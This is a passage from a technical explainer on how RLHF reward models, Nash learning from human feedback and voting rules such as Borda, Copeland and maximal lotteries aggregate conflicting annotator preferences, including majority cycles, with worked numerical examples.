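Sometimes the minimum doesn't exist. For example, if one response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. The argument still works, because the penalty adds a term that also increases with r(a).

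### A majority favourite that comes second

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green.

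A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings puts red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. The table compares the model's predictions with the votes.

| Comparison | Share of the five people | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns, as the derivation requires, but the reward model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue. A language model trained only to maximise this reward would almost always answer "red". In practice, developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, which weakens the effect.

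Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the outcome counterintuitive because a majority ranks blue first. A defender of Borda could answer that nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Green's influence, which comes from Borda's failure of independence, is harder to defend. If the five people compare only red and blue, blue scores higher, but adding green puts red ahead. A developer who adds a weak response to the comparison set can therefore change which of two strong responses the model learns to give.

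The scores also depend on how many judgments the developer collects on each pair. If the developer collects more than twice as many judgments on red against blue as on each of the other pairs, blue gets the highest score. The Borda result doesn't apply here because it assumes that pairs are sampled evenly. Many pipelines don't sample evenly, so their rankings partly reflect which comparisons the developers collected.

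Under even sampling, a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, so it can't come last. It wins more than half of the judgments against every rival, while the average win rate across all responses is exactly half.

### Information missing from the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction she was following. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both has to combine the two objectives, much as it combines the views of different people.

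Their main concern about Borda is that it ignores how much people care. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from leaving the grants out and 20% lose 10 units. The fitted score for leaving them out is ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than the score for including them, although leaving them out makes the average user 1.2 units worse off. The difference in scores would be the same if each user in the minority lost 1,000 units.

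A majority vote would make the same choice here, because Borda and majority rule agree when there are only two responses. Replacing Borda with a rule that respects majorities would fix the colour example but not this one. To fix this one, a developer would need some measure of how strongly people feel.

Fitting a reward model also gives each label equal weight, so an annotator who judges ten times as many pairs as a colleague has about ten times the influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise for society's preferences. Any other rule applied to the same pooled labels would have both problems.

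### What the fit does with a cycle

Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Each response wins two thirds of its judgments against one rival and one third against the other, so all three have the same total. The fitted model therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

We can measure how much accuracy this costs. The training loss per comparison is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With equal scores, q is always 1/2 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted the correct two-thirds majority on every pair would have a loss of

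−(2/3) × ln(2/3) − (1/3) × ln(1/3) = 0.637

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that no choice of scores can reach 0.637. To predict all three two-thirds majorities, a reward model would need r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) to each equal ln 2. They would then add up to 3 ln 2, but these differences always add up to zero.

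The loss of 0.057 per comparison is easy to miss, and it shrinks quickly as the majorities narrow. It is only about 0.001 for the cycle in the three Mallows camps, where each majority is 52.4%. Developers who watch the training loss are therefore unlikely to notice a cycle. They can't identify one from the scores either, because three responses that everyone finds equally good would also get equal scores.

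In a real dataset, the scores are never exactly equal, because random variation in the labels puts one response slightly ahead. With 100 independent labels per pair in the two-thirds cycle, the scores of two responses typically differ by about 0.15. Reinforcement learning can amplify this difference. With the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.15 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by more than four. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that this favours one response although it is no better than the others.

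### Simpler reward models only hide cycles

A typical reward model first converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from the embedding. Responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, meaning the gap between the model's loss and the best attainable one, splits exactly into two parts:

- Embedding loss is the cost of treating different responses as identical.
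- Agreement cost is the cost of fitting scores to the preferences that remain visible after this merging.

They show that richer embeddings reduce the embedding loss but raise a lower bound on the agreement cost, because they reveal more cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and real rankings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the agreement cost itself rose. The sum of the loss and the cost was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal.

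The paper's example suggests a more cautious reading. Three responses form the two-thirds cycle and have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. Its best fit predicts 50% for every pair, so its excess loss is 0.057. A reward model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses but has the same excess loss. This loss counts as embedding loss in the first model and as agreement cost in the second.

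More generally, if a larger embedding keeps all the features of a smaller one, the best attainable loss can't increase, because the reward model can ignore the extra features and give the same scores as before. The embeddings in the synthetic experiments have this property, so a higher total at large sizes must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting. Developers may have good reasons to limit embedding size, including the risk of overfitting, but a smaller embedding doesn't resolve a conflict between annotators.

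Dong and colleagues extend the decomposition to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still gives each response an implicit score, so it can't represent a cycle either.

### When a matching reward function exists

Liu and colleagues prove that some reward function matches the direction of every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. No reward function can match a cycle because, as noted earlier, scores cannot form one. If there are no cycles or ties, the majorities rank the responses, so we can give the lowest response a score of 1, the next a score of 2, and so on.

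If a beats b and c ties with both, there is no cycle, but a reward function that scores a above b can't give c the same score as both. It can still avoid reversing any strict majority.

The result is about whether a reward function that matches the majorities exists, not whether training finds it. In the colour example, the majorities don't cycle, and scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green rank every pair as the majority does, but the Bradley–Terry fit still puts red first.

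The Bradley–Terry model makes a much stronger assumption than the absence of cycles, because it also restricts the size of each majority. The odds that a is preferred to c must equal the odds for a over b times the odds for b over c. If 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, both odds are 1.5, so the odds for a over c must be 2.25, a majority of 69%. If only 60% prefer a to c, the majorities still form a ranking, but the Bradley–Terry model can't match all three percentages.

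| Annotators' preferences | Does a matching reward function exist? | Does an unrestricted, evenly sampled fit find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Bradley–Terry model | Yes | Yes |
| No cycle, but don't follow the model | Yes | Sometimes: yes in the 60% example, no in the colour example |
| Contain a majority cycle | No | No |

So even where cycles are rare, a developer still has to check whether the fitted reward function matches the majorities.

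### One evaluator per comparison

Pairwise majority consistency requires an aggregation rule to return the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. The colour example shows that a Bradley–Terry fit can violate this. Jiancong Xiao and co-authors defended RLHF in 2025. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of that defence, RLHF satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and the Condorcet criterion if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

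Counting wins shows why this assumption helps. With one label per pair, every share p(a, b) is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats. If the labels on m responses contain no cycle, the best response has m − 1 wins, the next has m − 2, and so on, so the Borda order matches the order of the labels. The disagreement between Borda and majority rule depends on the size of the majorities, which single labels don't record.

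But in this argument, the majority for each pair of colours is just one person's label. Suppose we draw one of the five people at random to label each pair. The fit is consistent with the labels it receives, but it puts blue, the group's Condorcet winner, first only 36% of the time, when blue wins both of its comparisons. Red comes first 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%.

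The defence also becomes weaker when a reward model generalises across prompts. Imagine 1,000 prompts that each offer the same choice among red, green and blue in different words, with one label on each pair. A reward model that gives similar responses similar scores will in effect pool the labels. Red beats blue in about 40% of the pooled labels, just as if many people had judged a single prompt, and the model puts red first. A reward model may therefore learn pooled preferences even from a dataset that was collected in line with the single-evaluator assumption.

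A developer with several labels per pair could instead replace each pair's shares with the majority's verdict before fitting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Xiao and co-authors show that weighting the loss by majority verdicts gives the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue would then have two wins, red one and green none. This guarantee also requires that scores can take any values.

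### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues study reward models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. This simplification describes a reward model that keeps its embedding fixed and trains only a final linear layer. They test whether the fitted model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition that the output respect unanimous preferences.

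An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit always satisfies Pareto optimality under even sampling. If everyone ranks *a* above *b*, then *a* gets more Borda points than *b* on every ballot, so it has the higher total and the fit ranks it higher. Linear reward models can violate Pareto optimality, even when each annotator's own preferences are linear in the same features.

The following example adapts the construction by Ge and colleagues. Four responses have two features each:

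- a has features (2, 1).
- b has features (1, 1).
- c has features (0, 0).
- d has features (−0.02, 0.03).

Nine of ten annotators value both features equally, so they rank the responses a, b, d, c from best to worst. The tenth dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the second, so she ranks them d, c, b, a. All ten prefer d to c.

If all ten annotators judge every pair, the linear Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of 1.21 and the second 0.57. The scores are 2.99 for a, 1.78 for b, 0 for c and −0.007 for d, so the model ranks c above d although every annotator prefers d to c. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because equal weights would have produced the majority ranking. An unrestricted fit to the same votes would have ranked all four in the majority order.

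In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, the loss heavily penalizes a large gap between the two scores, because such a gap makes the minority's answers look very unlikely. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small. The comparisons with the most influence on these weights are those between responses with very different features and those whose features differ in a common direction. In the example, c and d have almost the same features, so the unanimous preference between them has little effect on the weights.

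Ge and colleagues prove that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can both fail for a broad class of convex losses, including hinge loss and exponential loss, and not just for Bradley–Terry. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect weight vector in the proof, but say the theorem still holds once it is corrected.) Ge and colleagues also show that any linear rule based only on which response wins each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They construct a different linear rule that satisfies both requirements, but it isn't based on minimising a loss.

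These theorems show that reversals are possible, but not that they are common or serious. The constructions rely on pairs of nearly identical responses, whose scores differ only slightly. But two responses can have similar embeddings and still differ in an important way, such as when one medical answer gives a wrong dose. If the embeddings are almost the same, even a unanimous preference for the correct answer may have little effect on the fit.

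### More flexible rewards and better-spread comparisons

Both requirements can still fail when the reward depends on the features in a more complicated way. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree D, using a counterexample with three voters, two features and D(D + 1) + 2 responses. That is 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for one of degree ten. So more flexible rewards need larger sets of responses to fail in this way.

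Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, if their parameters are suitably bounded. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it can fail for deeper networks and transformers too.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the difference between the responses' features. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that these differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and that at least two voters have different preferences. Under these conditions, a linear Bradley–Terry fit always satisfies Pareto optimality, even for comparisons that aren't in the data.

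The proof uses the symmetry of the data. For weights of a given size, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and her own. Suppose the fitted weights reverse some direction that all the voters like. Turning the weights slightly towards that direction, while keeping their size the same, can reduce their angle to every voter's weights. This lowers the total loss, so the original weights weren't optimal.

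Both conditions on the data matter. Even when the directions are uniform, Pareto optimality can fail if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the feature differences, but covering the directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data, and one objection is that it may not be desirable in this setting. If 51% of voters have one set of weights and 49% have another, it requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, and to switch to the other group if two percentage points of voters change sides. A compromise between the two may be better. This objection is reasonable when the features measure matters of degree, such as tone or length, but weaker when one group is right about a factual question.

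Pareto optimality is easier to defend, though in a large group few comparisons are unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, like those that guide comparisons between responses in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, it is hard to justify giving it a lower reward.

### How often fitted rewards reverse majorities

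Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often violations occur in real data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic for deliberation. The researchers sampled 500 of the 2,710 groups at a time, converted each topic and statement into 768 features, and fitted one linear reward to all 2,000 statements in each sample.

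They compared the Bradley–Terry fit with a linear program that penalises each reversed majority directly. They broke any cycle in a group's majorities by dropping comparisons, but never unanimous ones. The table shows the share of the remaining comparisons that each reward reversed.

| Method | All comparisons | Unanimous | Majority but not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
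| Linear program | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The linear program's low rates show that some weights agree with nearly all the majorities, so the features were not the main obstacle. The Bradley–Terry fit produces different weights. With 768 features, a linear reward can normally put four statements on one topic in any order. The difficulty comes from using the same weights for 500 topics.

The 22.7% figure probably overstates the harm. It counts a reversed 3–2 majority the same as a reversed 4–1 majority, and a 3–2 majority is weak evidence of what a wider population wants. A reward model trained on many topics may correctly reverse some of these majorities, unless the five people are themselves the group entitled to decide.

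The 2.2% figure is smaller but harder to justify, because an unrestricted fit would not have reversed any unanimous preferences. The three Bradley–Terry figures imply that about a quarter of the comparisons were unanimous, so the fit reversed roughly 17 unanimous preferences across 500 topics.

All these rates were measured on the comparisons used for fitting. With 768 weights and about 3,000 comparisons, the linear program may have fitted some noise, so its advantage could be smaller on new topics. The rates also come from only one dataset and one embedding. Developers can measure the rates for their own reward models by setting aside some prompts, collecting several labels on each pair of responses, and counting reversals separately for narrow, wide and unanimous majorities.

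## Choosing an aggregation rule when majorities may cycle

Any choice from a majority cycle goes against some majority. Voting rules differ in which majority they override, and some choose among the alternatives by lottery. The choice of rule depends on what a developer wants most, such as respect for majorities, a fair share for each group, or the highest average benefit.

### One profile under eight rules

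Suppose eleven annotators rank three responses from best to worst. Five rank them a, b, c; four rank them b, c, a; and two rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 7 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 2, and c beats a by 6 to 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places: a 5, b 4, c 2 | a |
| Borda | Points: b 13, a 12, c 8 | b |
| Veto | Last places: b 2, a 4, c 5 | b |
| Copeland | One win and one loss each | Three-way tie |
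| Maximin | Worst defeats: a by 1, b by 3, c by 7 | a |
| Kemeny | The ranking a b c reverses the fewest preferences, 12 of 33 | a |
| Random dictatorship | Each annotator's favourite has a 1/11 chance | a 5/11, b 4/11, c 2/11 |
| Maximal lottery | See below | a 7/11, b 1/11, c 3/11 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model with unrestricted scores would also put b first, because it follows the Borda count.

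A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives that no alternative or other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Suppose a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 7, and c beats a by 1, and let p, q and r be the probabilities of a, b and c. Against a, the lottery gains 1 vote when it draws c and loses 3 when it draws b, so r must be at least 3q. By the same reasoning, 3p must be at least 7r for b not to beat the lottery, and 7q must be at least p for c not to beat it. All three conditions hold only if p, q and r are in the ratio 7:1:3. In any three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

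This is why b, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share. Most of its Borda points come from its 9–2 win over c. Because b beats c by so much, a small share of b is enough to stop c from beating the lottery, and a larger share would let a beat the lottery. Response a gets the largest share because it is one vote away from being the Condorcet winner. If one of the two annotators with the ranking c a b changed it to a c b, a would beat both other responses and its probability would rise from 64% to 100%.

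If the eleven annotators are a sample from a larger population, collecting more labels on a and c could make it unnecessary to choose between the rules.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a preference model to estimate the share of people who prefer one response to another for a given prompt. Unlike a reward model, this model can represent a cycle.

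The developer then sets up a game between two policies, meaning two ways of responding to prompts. Each policy produces a response, and each player wants the preference model to favour its own. The developer looks for a policy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where P is the expected share of people who prefer π's response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The game treats both players alike, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

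Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is a maximal lottery. If n people have strict preferences, the share who prefer x to y is 1/2 plus the majority margin divided by 2n, so using shares instead of margins as payoffs doesn't change the best strategy. The result also holds if indifferent people pick at random between the two responses. Developers should therefore vary which response appears first, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't distort the shares.

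One way to find the equilibrium is to train a policy against itself. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(w/η) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where w is the response's win rate against the current policy's own responses and η controls the size of the step. With the eleven annotators and a policy that starts with equal probabilities, the first win rates are 53% for a, 56% for b and 41% for c. The first step follows the Borda order because a win rate against equally likely opponents is a rescaled Borda score. As b becomes more common, a's win rate rises, and as a becomes more common, c's win rate rises.

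The policy may keep circling in this way. As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the theory guarantees that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but this guarantee does not cover a model released from a single round.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the Nash method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between red, green and blue. With the five people described earlier, the RLHF model nearly always answered "red", while the Nash model nearly always answered "blue", the Condorcet winner. When green was left out of the comparisons, the RLHF model switched to "blue" and the Nash model still answered "blue". When the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, the Nash model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model always answered "green".

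They conclude that the Nash method is robust to irrelevant alternatives, but the experiment tests this only where there is a Condorcet winner. In the eleven-annotator example, b has a probability of 1/11. If the developer removes b, c's probability rises from 3/11 to 1, because c beats a by 6 to 5.

### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If the equilibrium always gives one response, no other response beats it, so without ties it beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner, it wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives another response, so no such policy can be an equilibrium. A cycle among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner therefore does not affect the equilibrium.

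According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), the developers of Nash learning argued that it can produce more varied output than reward-based methods. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that it can preserve minority preferences. They expect the equilibrium usually to mix several responses, because Condorcet winners become unlikely as responses are added. This expectation, like their theorem on cycles, applies to the rankings of a few annotators. A preference model trained on many people's labels estimates the majorities of the whole population, and if those have a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium gives only that response.

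*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where slightly more than half of the population prefers one of two responses. Both RLHF and Nash learning then always give the more popular response.

This result assumes no penalty for departing from the original model. A penalty makes the change more gradual. Suppose the original model gives the two responses equally often and 51% of people prefer the first. In the penalised game, the first response has probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/τ)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. That is 52.5% for τ = 0.1, 73% for τ = 0.01 and more than 99.9% for τ = 0.001. The probability of the response the minority prefers therefore depends on τ, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

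When the equilibrium does mix responses, their probabilities need not match the shares of annotators who rank them first. Four of the eleven annotators rank b first and two rank c first, yet c gets three times b's probability. Liu and colleagues also give an example in which four responses form a cycle but the equilibrium uses only three of them, so people who prefer the fourth never get it.

Mixing also gives users different answers to the same question. With probabilities of 7/11, 1/11 and 3/11, two users get different answers 51% of the time. Language models usually have some randomness anyway, and a lottery is a defensible way to choose between jokes or writing styles when people disagree. It is harder to justify for questions about a medicine dose or who qualifies for a benefit.

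Maximal lotteries can also be manipulated. Suppose one annotator with the ranking b c a reports c b a instead. The margin of b over c falls from 7 to 5, and the lottery changes to 5/9 for a, 1/9 for b and 3/9 for c. The chance of a, her least favourite response, falls from 64% to 56%, and the chance of b, her favourite, rises from 9% to 11%. She made b more likely by ranking it lower, which violates monotonicity. Kim and colleagues list such violations among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

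### Experiments and costs

Nash learning has done well in several comparisons, but none of those below measures how it handles real cycles. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF-trained summarisation model in experiments by Munos and colleagues.

Tsai and colleagues independently tested Direct Nash Optimization, a method that Corby Rosset and co-authors proposed in 2024. In each of three rounds, the model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated these and a response of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The model was then trained to favour the higher-rated response in pairs whose ratings were far enough apart. The runs date from 2024, so the models are old by current standards.

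The table shows win rates against GPT-4o, adjusted for response length because judges tend to favour long answers.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Direct Nash Optimization, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

Average response length also grew, from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from about 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral. GPT-4o rated the training responses, judged the results and was the opponent. Tsai and colleagues cite later work showing that a judge tends to favour models trained on its own output. They ran each configuration only once. Against an older version of GPT-4, Llama trained with ordinary DPO did better than Llama after either of the first two rounds of the Nash method, but worse than after the third.

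A more basic reason not to treat these gains as evidence about cycles is that the practical version of the method gives each response a single rating, and ratings cannot form a cycle. Its training step is the same as DPO's, and Tsai and colleagues say the practical version doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees of Nash learning. The improvement may come from using fresh responses in each round and from GPT-4o's own responses. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's responses was one of three changes that each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

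The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Using each of the dataset's about 64,000 prompts once means generating about 320,000 responses, in addition to GPT-4o's responses and ratings. Replacing GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open model kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral.

A developer can also compute an equilibrium without training the model. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw N responses to a prompt, compare every pair with a preference model, and use a linear program to find the equilibrium among them. With N = 64, the win rate against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% for summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on the HelpSteer2 dataset, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. A language model judged responses to 100 prompts from each dataset, so each rate has a standard error of up to about five points. On summaries, the method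 roughly matched a model fine-tuned with DPO.

This method needs 2,016 comparisons for each prompt when N = 64, whereas a reward model needs only 64 scores. Hosseini and colleagues prove a guarantee, but it requires at least 4 ln(2/ε) × C responses. Here ε is the preference model's typical error, and C is 1 divided by the probability of the original model's least likely response. If ε is 0.1, 64 responses are enough only when every possible response has a probability of at least 19%. No realistic language model meets that condition, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

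### Offering several responses

If a developer lets each user pick from a few responses or models, there is no need to choose a single winner, so a majority cycle no longer matters. In the eleven-annotator example, offering a and b gives nine people their first choice and the other two their second.

Lin and colleagues call a menu of k alternatives α-winning if, for every alternative left out, at least a share α of voters prefer something on the menu to it. The table shows the largest α that a menu can almost certainly achieve under impartial culture in two limits.

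| Menu size k | Number of alternatives grows, voters fixed: 1 − 1/k | Number of voters grows, alternatives fixed: 1 − 1/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The first limit is closer to RLHF, although the number of voters must still be large enough for the theorem to apply.

The earlier argument about Condorcet winners explains the value 1 − 1/k. Suppose we divide the n voters into k equal groups of s = n/k and, for each group, put on the menu the alternative that is closest to the top on all the group's ballots. With m alternatives, this choice will be in about the top m^(−1/s) fraction of each of those ballots. The chance that a given rival ranks above the groups' choices on t particular ballots is therefore about m^(−t/s). Among m rivals, we should expect some to do this on nearly s ballots, but almost none on many more. So the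 strongest rival beats the whole menu for about n/k voters, and the remaining fraction of voters, 1 − 1/k, prefer something on the menu.

A stricter requirement is that, for each alternative left out, a share α of voters must prefer the same menu item to it. Lin and colleagues show that the largest share a menu of k items can guarantee is then 1/2 − 1/(2k) in the limit as the number of alternatives grows. This is 25% for two items and 40% for five, and no menu size reaches a majority. So a menu helps because different people can choose different items.

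These figures assume random preferences, and real people usually agree more. But Lin and colleagues also cite a result that holds for any set of preferences, however many voters and alternatives there are. There is always a menu of five alternatives such that, for any alternative left out, at least half the voters prefer something on the menu to it. It is still unknown whether a menu of three is always enough.

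A menu can let each user choose between a short answer and a long one, but a rule about when a model should refuse dangerous requests must apply to everyone, because other people may bear the consequences. Menus also take effort to read, and someone still has to decide which options to include.

### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues propose that a policy should reflect how many people support each response. Their first requirement, population-proportional alignment, is that each response's probability must be at least α × w, where w is the share of people who rank that response first, and α is positive and may depend on the profile. When α is 1, every response's probability is exactly its share of first choices.

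The second requirement limits manipulation. If the people who rank a response first misreport together, they can raise its probability to at most γ₁w + γ₂, where w is their share of the population, γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore give its favourite a probability of 1 only if it includes the whole population.

Borda and maximal lotteries violate both requirements for every choice of these constants, as the bare-majority example shows. Random dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, with α = 1 and γ₁ = 1, but it requires people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't always reveal. If half a population has the ranking a b c and the other half has c b a, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half have b a c and half have c a b. The pairwise data are identical, although the first choices are a and c in the first population and b and c in the second.

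This limitation doesn't contradict the earlier result about pooled RLHF and random dictatorship, because that result treats each query as a choice between two responses. With only two responses, the share of people who prefer one to the other is also the share who rank it first.

Kim and colleagues instead work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the pairwise comparisons. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest share against any rival. In the eleven-annotator example, these limits are 5/11 for a, 4/11 for b and 2/11 for c. The limits add up to 1, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. Usually the comparisons allow a range of shares, and the method builds a policy that stays close to that range. A setting in the method moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

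Proportionality suits questions with several acceptable answers, such as which book to recommend. It works poorly when one answer is harmful, because if 5% of people rank that answer first, it would appear about 5% of the time. It also depends only on first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second may get no probability.

### Welfare lost by using rankings only

Majority criteria give little guidance for choosing among responses in a cycle, so one alternative is to choose the response that would benefit people most on average. Suppose each of the eleven annotators gets a benefit of 1 from her first choice, u from her second and 0 from her third. The total benefit is 5 + 2u for a, 4 + 5u for b and 2 + 4u for c, so b has the highest total whenever a second choice is worth more than a third of a first choice.

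With u = 1/2, b gives a total of 6.5 and a gives 6. The maximal lottery gives only 5.5 on average, the same as picking one of the three responses at random. This happens in every three-way cycle if benefits are evenly spaced, because the lottery ties with each of the three responses, which makes its expected Borda score the average of theirs.

Rankings don't measure how much each person benefits from an alternative, and two people with the same ranking may benefit differently. A rule that uses only rankings can therefore miss the alternative with the highest average benefit. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio of that highest average to the average benefit from the alternative it picks. If the distortion is 2, the rule's pick always gives at least half of the highest average benefit.

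If people report their rankings without error, Borda and Copeland have unlimited distortion. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that this changes when reports are noisy. They assume benefits between 0 and 1 and a Plackett–Luce model in which a voter prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_x − u_y))). A higher β means less noise. As the number of voters grows, the distortion of both Borda and Copeland is at most

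β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for any number of alternatives. They also cite a proof by Gölz and co-authors that maximal lotteries achieve half this value.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Borda and Copeland: at most | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Noise helps because it reveals how much people care. People choose almost at random when they have little at stake, and more consistently when they have a lot. In the college-advice example, suppose now that 80% of people gain 0.1 from leaving out the grants and 20% lose 1, so including them is better on average. With little noise (β = 10), 58% of judgments favour leaving the grants out, and the majority makes the worse choice. With more noise (β = 1), only 47% do, so the majority favours including them.

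Random dictatorship does much worse on this measure. Its distortion can be nearly as large as the number of alternatives, because a person's favourite may be worth nothing to everyone else. Plurality can also do badly when there are many alternatives and little noise.

These results support using Borda, and therefore ordinary reward models, when average benefit is the goal. They also complicate the usual contrast between welfare and majority rule, since maximal lotteries depend only on majority margins and have the better worst-case guarantee. Alipour and Goyal prove that for large β, a deterministic rule that uses pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 0.625β, compared with 0.5β for the lottery. Borda can still do better than the lottery outside the worst case, as it does in the eleven-annotator example with u = 1/2.

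The guarantees depend on the noise model. The method will treat strong interests as weak when annotators are inconsistent because they are tired, and will treat slight preferences as strong when annotators hold them firmly. The results also require many voters, so they guarantee little for a developer with five annotators.

### A guide to choosing

A developer should first test whether an apparent cycle is real, as described earlier, unless the annotators are the people entitled to decide. The table then suggests where to start in choosing a rule. The percentages come from particular models and elections, so they are only rough guides to a new dataset.

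| Annotators and alternatives | Likely cycles | Exposure to manipulation | Suitable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–15 annotators, 3–5 responses | About a 6–25% chance of no Condorcet winner if rankings are random, and usually less if people agree | High if annotators know each other's views | Maximin or Kemeny with a tie-break fixed in advance, or a menu of two responses |
| 3–15 annotators, hundreds of responses | A cycle somewhere is almost certain, and there is often no Condorcet winner | High, because few people judge each pair | Borda scores to make a shortlist, then a new vote on the shortlist |
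| Hundreds of annotators or more, few responses, a clear leader | Rare: fewer than 2% of large political elections lack a Condorcet winner | Low, because a coalition needs a fixed share of the votes | Maximin or Kemeny to follow majorities, Borda to favour average benefit |
| Hundreds of annotators or more, three responses, close majorities | About 9% if rankings are random, and up to 50% if one pair is tied and the others are not | High for coalitions of about √n people | A menu, or a maximal lottery if varying answers are acceptable |
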